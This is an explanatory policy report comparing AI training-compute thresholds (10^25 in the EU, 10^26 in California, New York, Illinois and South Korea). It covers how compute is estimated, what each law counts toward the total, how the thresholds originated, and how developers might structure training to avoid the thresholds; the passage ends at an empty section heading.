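# Training-compute thresholds in the EU and the United States: the gap between them and the scope for regulatory arbitrage

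## Training compute and how laws use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers have used it to decide which models are subject to safety duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while laws in California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of 10^26. A model between the two thresholds can therefore be subject to duties in the EU but not under the American laws. The tenfold gap also raises the concern that developers may arrange their work to stay below a threshold.

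### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication, on decimal numbers. The legal thresholds all apply to the total number of these operations used in training. This total is easily confused with chip speed, which is measured in FLOP per second, because writers often shorten both units to "FLOPs". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's performance corresponds to the car's speed.

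*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 53,000 of these chips would perform 10^25 operations in a week and 10^26 in ten weeks. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study with the same main title for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put typical utilisation at 20 to 60 per cent of the theoretical peak.

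One standard way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. The other starts from the model's design and the amount of data, and requires knowing what training consists of.

### The stages of training

A language model is built from parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model learns to predict the next one. For years pre-training took nearly all the training compute. The research group Epoch AI, in an article with policy writers at Google DeepMind, puts its share at 90 to 99 per cent when the EU drafted its AI Act.

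Post-training comes next and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

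Post-training used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues calculated from Meta's published details that supervised fine-tuning of its Llama 3.1 405B model took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1 per cent of pre-training. That changed with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's compute budget for post-training. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Even a short period of growth at that pace would bring reasoning training to most of the compute budget, after which its growth would have to slow.

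Developers also use compute to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model produces to train another. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data came to about 25 per cent of the pre-training budget, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Compute is used to train the teacher, to generate its outputs for the student, and to train the student. Training the student can take far less compute than training the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Counting only the student's training will therefore give a low figure for a strong model, and the laws differ on which of these three uses count towards the total.

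### The standard estimate

In a dense model every parameter takes part in processing every token. For such models the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Passing one token forward through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so a token of synthetic data costs about a third as much to produce as it costs to train a model of the same size on it.

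The formula leaves out operations whose number depends on how much text the model reads at once. The 2020 paper treats these as minor when the network's internal width is more than a twelfth of that text's length in tokens. The European Commission (2025) adopted the formula in its guidelines for providers but restated the condition in terms of the total number of parameters, which practically any language model would meet.

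Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example because Meta published the inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

and Meta reports the same figure for pre-training. The model lies between the thresholds, and not narrowly. Meta could have trained it on 5 trillion tokens and still passed 10^25, or on 40 trillion and stayed below 10^26. Adding 1 per cent for fine-tuning changes nothing.

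The chip-based method gives a plausible result. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, an assumed but typical value, that cluster would take about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is within the two to four months that large training runs usually last.

The two methods often agree less well. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission lets providers choose their method as long as, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. Errors of this size are small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds, but they matter for a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, because its actual training compute could be above or below the EU threshold.

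Many recent models use a different design, the mixture of experts. The network contains many sub-networks, the "experts", and routes each token through only a few of them. The other parameters are not used in computing that token, so N should include only the active ones. Erben and colleagues recommend this, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does so in its estimates for open models. A model's total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether it crosses a legal threshold. For example, if a model had 405 billion parameters in total but used a tenth of them for each token, training it on Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

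### Why lawmakers chose compute

Legislators wanted to cover the models most capable of serious harm, but nobody can measure that capability directly, especially before a model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used compute, with a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump later revoked the order, but by then the approach had spread.

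Training compute appealed to lawmakers in large part because a company can calculate it before training starts. A major run uses tens of thousands of chips, so the company plans it in detail. Knowing the total in advance lets a regulator ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model. Capability tests, by contrast, need a trained model, and the number of users is known only after release.

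Compute is also a single number, which a company can calculate from the model's design or from its hardware records. A cloud provider could in principle confirm the number without seeing the design. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

Compute thresholds make sense only if training compute is related to what a model can do. Researchers had found scaling laws, which show that a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls regularly as training compute rises. Practical abilities improve less regularly. For instance, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. But when the EU wrote its threshold, models trained with more compute were consistently stronger.

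Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. They assumed a low rental price and left out staff and all costs beyond pre-training.

### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, which compute doesn't measure. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that crossing a threshold should oblige a developer to notify the authorities, evaluate the model and take a few precautions. The results of the evaluations should then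 determine which safeguards the model needs, and the developer should be free to drop precautions that prove unnecessary.

Regulators in other fields already use a cheap, imprecise test to decide whether an expensive one is needed. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which carries out a thorough ecological risk assessment only after contaminants exceed a certain concentration.

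Using the compute threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that many high-compute models are harmless. A harmless model above the threshold goes on to an evaluation, so the mistake does limited harm. The argument is much weaker against the opposite error, because a dangerous model below the threshold is not evaluated unless the law gives officials another way to cover it, as EU law does.

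Before reasoning models appeared, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much. Epoch AI's comparison of two OpenAI models suggests that this count would now leave out training that makes a model much more capable. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The reasoning model o1, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that the additional training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

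Part of that gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when it answers, and the compute this uses is not training compute. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime imposes a duty based on this compute. The paper also suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers.

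Heim has since helped revise the case in a study with Erben and others. They accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They recommend counting all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, at any stage, and using thresholds more narrowly, to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for scrutiny. This approach works only as long as the most advanced models are also among those with the most compute. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that they probably would be.

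### Regulatory arbitrage and ordinary efficiency

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies while the activity itself stays much the same. Under a compute threshold, a developer might try to avoid the duties in three ways while still producing a model of the same capability.

One way to stay under the EU threshold is to divide the training. If a run the size of Llama's were split into four equal parts, each would use 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the threshold, unless the law added the parts together. The parts could be successive runs, separate models that the developer later combines, or the work of different companies.

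A developer might instead move the training to a place with a higher threshold or none. This helps only if the developer's legal duties depend on where the computers are. If a law applies to anyone who offers the model in its territory, moving the training makes no difference.

Finally, a developer can withhold a release, either by keeping the model out of one market or by using it only inside the company. A company that stays out of Europe avoids the duties there but loses the revenue. It may still keep much of the benefit if it uses a powerful model for its own research, so how far withholding counts as arbitrage depends on what the developer does with the model.

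Using less compute because methods have improved differs from hiding compute, since the operations saved never took place. Heim and Koessler call such gains "natural progress", and note that with a fixed method, a developer who cuts compute also cuts capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP (the American threshold) would take 10^25 (the European one) after about two and a half years, even if no one tried to avoid regulation.

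Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic's data also show that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own capability index.

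A capable model may fall below the threshold for ordinary technical or commercial reasons, or because its developer wanted to avoid the rule. The regulator faces the same model either way, but anyone judging the developer's conduct needs to know the reason and cannot infer it from the compute total. Distillation is hard to judge because developers use it mainly to make models faster and cheaper to run, but it also lowers the total wherever the law excludes the teacher model's compute. Erben and colleagues warn that every regulatory definition of compute creates an incentive for designs that technically comply but defeat the definition's purpose. Better evidence of arbitrage would be a step that disadvantages the developer except by securing a lighter rule, such as splitting up a training run that would have been cheaper to do whole.

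## The thresholds in force and what crossing them requires

Five enacted laws use training compute to decide which developers must take safety measures. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act already apply, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while the other four laws use 10^26. Crossing the EU threshold creates a presumption that the provider can contest and the European Commission can supplement, whereas the thresholds in the American states are part of a definition, which leaves officials no discretion.

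| Law | Threshold | Legal effect | Second test | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; the Commission can also designate models below it | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
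| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Definition | Revenue over $500 million for the full duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each model, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Definition | Same as California | Similar to California, plus registration and 72-hour incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
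| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Definition | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | Condition for safety duties | Further criteria on technology and risk | Assess and reduce risks, run a risk-management system | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 22 January 2026 |

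### The EU's two compute figures

The AI Act has a lower tier for general-purpose models and an upper tier for those with systemic risk, each with its own compute figure. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. A company can't tell from that definition whether its model qualifies, so the European Commission added a number in its 2025 guidelines. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The first draft used 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick.

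By the standard formula, a model with 7 billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens of training, so the lower tier includes many fairly small models. But the figure is only an "indicative criterion", and it appears in the guidelines, not in the Act. A model that only transcribes speech could exceed 10^23 and still be too narrow to count as general-purpose.

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers in the lower tier must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act exempts most free and open-source models from the documentation duty unless they enter the upper tier.

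Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model is in the upper tier, for models with systemic risk, if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package, but this figure remains in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

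Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level" (Prighter's reprint of the provisions, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

The definition of "systemic risk" that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In 2024 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gave the examples of help with chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation. The American state laws cover far fewer harms, so a company that complies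 with them may not have done the risk assessment that the EU requires.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, held what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. Most of these providers had signed a code of practice on how to meet the duties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

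Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million. California can fine the same company at most $1 million per violation.

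### Placing a model on the market

The EU duties depend on whether a provider places the model on the EU market. The Act defines this as first making the model available for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. The European Commission confirms that the provider's location makes no difference.

A company that builds its model into a chatbot and releases the chatbot in the EU has also placed the model on the market, even if it doesn't offer the model separately. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also apply to a model used in internal processes if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others, or if they affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that used its own large model to decide on loans would probably meet this description, even if customers never used the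 model directly.

The EU AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. A model that a developer uses only for AI research may therefore remain outside the rules, however much compute was used to train it.

The first duty for a model to be released in the EU can arise well before its release. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition for systemic risk, "or it becomes known that it will be met". A provider may know this before training starts, so one that doesn't compare its training compute with the 10^25 threshold until release has probably missed the deadline.

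### How the EU presumption works

A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it must offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, because of its specific characteristics, "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if its arguments fail, the model keeps its classification. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that the Commission's guidelines tie these arguments to the model's capabilities.

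The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced current models, so some providers have a reasonable case that their models lack them. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier in 2023, but one of the same size and ability today would be far behind it, and its provider could submit test results to show this. As the best models improve, more providers of models above 10^25 FLOP should be able to make this argument, though they will still have had to notify the Commission and gather evidence.

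A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can enter the upper tier in two ways. The first is to meet the capability test itself. Compute only creates a presumption, so a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and matches the leading models also has high-impact capabilities, and its provider must notify the Commission. This duty is hard to enforce because Article 51 sets no required benchmark or score. A provider can also more easily claim ignorance of how its model compared with others than of its own compute total.

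The other way is for the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, benchmark results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

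Designation lets the EU respond when better methods produce a dangerous model with little compute. It is slower than applying a fixed threshold because officials must first learn of the model and collect evidence about it. Until then, a provider that sees no high-impact capabilities in its model will treat it as an ordinary general-purpose model.

### How the American definitions work

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many uses. New York and Illinois copied both definitions almost word for word.

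A definition of this kind has no exceptions, so state officials cannot exempt a harmless model that took 1.1 × 10^26 operations or apply the Act to one that took 9 × 10^25 and proves unusually good at designing pathogens. This is a practical concern because some of the Claude models that set performance records in 2026 took less than 10^26. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

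SB 53's duties concern only frontier models, with a partial exception for its whistleblower protections. These are in a separate chapter of the Labor Code, which describes catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model. Once one large model makes a company a frontier developer, its safety staff are therefore legally protected when they report dangers from its smaller models too.

Some duties in SB 53 apply before a model is released. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. It must publish a report when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than mainly development or evaluation. But the largest developers must also assess the risks of using frontier models internally and send summaries of their assessments to the state. A developer that keeps a model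 to itself can therefore have duties in California when it would have none in the EU.

All three states define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death of or serious injury to more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not include large-scale discrimination, which the EU counts as a systemic risk.

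### The $500 million revenue test

Passing 10^26 operations of training compute makes a company a frontier developer. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. All three states use the same test. Any revenue counts, even if it is unrelated to AI. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a large group cannot avoid the test by giving its AI work to a subsidiary with no sales.

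The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If a developer earned $400 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027, it would be in the lower tier throughout 2027 and move to the upper tier on 1 January 2028. The test can be a poor measure of a start-up's resources, because investment does not count as revenue. A new company could raise several billion dollars, train one of the world's most capable models and still be in the lower tier when it released the model.

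In California, a frontier developer below the revenue line has four main duties:

- It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model. The report gives the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
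- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models.
- It must not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers, and it must tell them their rights.

The basic transparency report doesn't have to cover how dangerous the model is. SB 53's civil penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that failed to publish its report would break the law without risking a fine under that section. Whistleblowers can sue, and a court can order a company to stop retaliating. The main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois also cover only large developers.

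Large frontier developers have heavier duties. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside testers, and protects unreleased models from theft. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. It must also summarise its risk assessments and their results in its transparency reports. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

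The state requires a developer to set out its own framework of rules and follow it, but does not dictate which risks are acceptable or which safeguards to use. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point, on the grounds that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. However, a developer can satisfy much of the law with an undemanding framework. EU law is stricter on this point, since Article 55 requires the provider to mitigate systemic risks regardless of its own policy.

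### What New York, Illinois and South Korea add

New York's law follows California's closely, but gives a developer less time to report an incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours after the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Large frontier developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, renew the registration every two years, and share the office's running costs. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day. The Act exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities and, unlike California's law, includes no whistleblower protections.

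Illinois has the most demanding of the three state laws and the only one that requires someone outside the company to check that a developer follows its framework. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

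The Illinois duty to publish a framework starts in 2028, but transparency reports have no start date of their own, so they appear to be due from 1 January 2027. Large developers would then have to summarise assessments made under their frameworks before they are required to publish those frameworks. This should cause few companies problems in practice, because California already requires large frontier developers to have a framework.

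South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10^26, the same as the American figure. The decree also sets criteria for the state of the technology and the level of risk, so high compute is necessary but not sufficient for the duties to apply. The duties cover AI systems, not models. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a risk-management system for accidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. A company that ignores these duties risks much less than it would under the American rules. The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

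### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

President Biden set the American threshold in October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. The order required companies to tell the federal government about models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Both figures were provisional, and the Department of Commerce could replace them. No known model had reached 10^26 at the time, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models.

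In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report quarterly on training runs above 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. The department never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025.

A week before that, in January 2025, the Biden administration had issued an export rule that used the same number. It would have required a licence to send abroad the weights, or trained parameters, of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless their developers had published the weights. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. None of these three federal measures remains in effect, but state law still uses their 10^26 threshold.

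The EU settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the final negotiations over the AI Act, which ended in December 2023. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and France, Germany and Italy resisted binding ones until late in the talks. The compromise placed light duties on all such models and heavier ones on the most capable. The Commission said at the time that the threshold would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

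Much of the tenfold gap therefore exists because lawmakers in Brussels wanted to include the best existing models, while officials in Washington wanted to hear about future ones. Neither side based its threshold on a measurement of how much compute makes a model dangerous.

The two thresholds also differed in how much they cost to reach. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated both costs. If Nvidia H100 chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. Adding 50 per cent for bugs and failed runs, Clark's estimate comes to about $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25.

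These estimates were rough and are now mainly of historical interest. Clark assumed that developers would train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as the more usual 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers, both costs would roughly double. From the comparison, Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected when it drafted the law, because very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, while many had spent more than $10 million. This prediction did not depend on the exact prices.

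SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. New York's original RAISE Act used the same two tests and also covered some models made by distillation, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. At Clark's prices, the two tests were nearly equivalent. The laws now in force have dropped the cost test, which would have exempted more and more models above 10^26 as computing became cheaper.

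### How legislators narrowed SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first partly met this objection by also covering foundation models below the compute threshold.

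The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes legislators made to answer the bill's opponents. They excluded every foundation model trained with less than 10^26 operations. They raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors and made risk assessments for internal use confidential.

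Earlier versions of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The final text omits that power and instead requires the Department of Technology to advise the Legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions. The committee noted in its analysis that better training methods may reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm. If that happens, lowering California's threshold would require a new law.

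New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed a stricter RAISE Act in 2025, then replaced it with the present text before the original took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the amended Act, the new state office can add reporting requirements but can only recommend changes to the definitions. The agency in charge in Illinois can likewise only recommend changes.

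Unlike the states, the EU kept the flexibility to adjust its threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission would do so through a delegated act, which becomes law unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period.

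## What each law counts toward the total

The EU and California count training compute differently, so a model released in both can have a different total under each law. The EU count is broader and comes with detailed guidance. California's law covers the question in one sentence, which New York and Illinois copied. That sentence settles how to treat compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which can be large enough to determine whether the law applies.

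### The wording of the rules

Article 51(2) of the AI Act applies its threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training". Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, explains that this covers work done before release to make the model more capable. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The European Commission generalised this in its July 2025 guidelines, which say that providers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

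The article is binding, the recital helps courts interpret it, and the guidelines are not binding. The European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider would have a weak case for leaving out synthetic data altogether, because the recital names it. It could more plausibly dispute details that appear only in the guidelines, such as the treatment of discarded samples.

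The Commission uses a narrower count for the 10^23 figure that marks a general-purpose model. It includes only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", so a company with a small model doesn't have to work out how much compute it used to generate synthetic data.

California's enacted law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. The total must include the compute for the first training run. If the developer later changes an earlier foundation model through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", the compute for those changes counts too.

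Whether compute used to generate a training dataset counts depends largely on the word "include". Lawyers often read it as introducing examples, in which case other compute that went into training the model counts too. But a developer can reply that the examples all change a model's parameters, whereas generating a dataset is preparation for training, like paying people to write one. The aim of tracking the most advanced models favours the broad reading, but a court might hesitate to impose a penalty of up to $1 million for misjudging an item the legislature never mentioned.

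The New York State Senate copied California's counting sentence word for word. The Illinois General Assembly used it too, but changed the definition of a frontier developer. In California and New York, a company qualifies as a frontier developer once it starts training a model and "intends to use" enough compute. Illinois omits "intends to use" and covers anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model using enough compute. A company that starts a run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations probably qualifies in Illinois on the first day too, though it could argue that it doesn't qualify until the run passes 10^26.

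### The items compared

The table compares how the rules treat each use of compute. "Probably" means the text doesn't name the item, so its treatment is inferred from the general wording.

| Use of compute | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted: "pre-training" | Counted: "original training run" |
| Fine-tuning | Counted: "fine-tuning" | Counted: "subsequent fine-tuning" |
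| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | Counted: "parameter updates" | Counted: "reinforcement learning" |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | Probably counted: "contributed or will contribute" | Probably counted: "computing for" reinforcement learning |
| Private synthetic data | Counted: "synthetic data generation" | Unsettled |
| Public synthetic data | Excluded: "publicly accessible" | Unsettled |
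| Synthetic samples generated but not used | Counted if the data is private: "including discarded data" | Unsettled |
| Abandoned training runs | Probably excluded: "lessons learnt by humans" | Probably excluded: not what the model "was trained using" |
| Research experiments | Excluded: "exploratory research projects" | Probably excluded, for the same reason |
| Training a reward model | Excluded: "auxiliary model(s)" | Unsettled |
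| Running a reward model | Probably counted: "contributed or will contribute" | Probably counted: "computing for" reinforcement learning |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Excluded: "recomputation of activations" | Unsettled |
| Evaluation | Excluded: "purely diagnostic processes" | Probably excluded: not training |
| Answering users after release | Excluded: "prior to deployment" | Excluded: not training |

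### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate the model's attempts and to train on them. By the standard estimate, generating a token takes 2 operations per active parameter and training on it takes 6. If the developer trains once on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the total. If it trains on only one attempt in four, generation takes 8 operations for every 6 used in training, or 57 per cent of the total. Leaving out the compute used for generation could therefore more than halve the figure for this stage.

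The Commission's guidelines don't name these attempts, but the general rule covers them because the model learns from them. The rule on private synthetic data also covers them, since they are text that a model produced for its own training. In the American laws, the phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning seems broad enough to include them, since this kind of training requires them.

The EU guidelines count any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, whatever its purpose. A provider therefore can't exclude safety training on the grounds that it isn't meant to "enhance" capabilities. Erben and colleagues advise against a safety exemption because a technique intended for safety can also make a model more capable, and developers often can't separate the two effects.

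### Synthetic and discarded data

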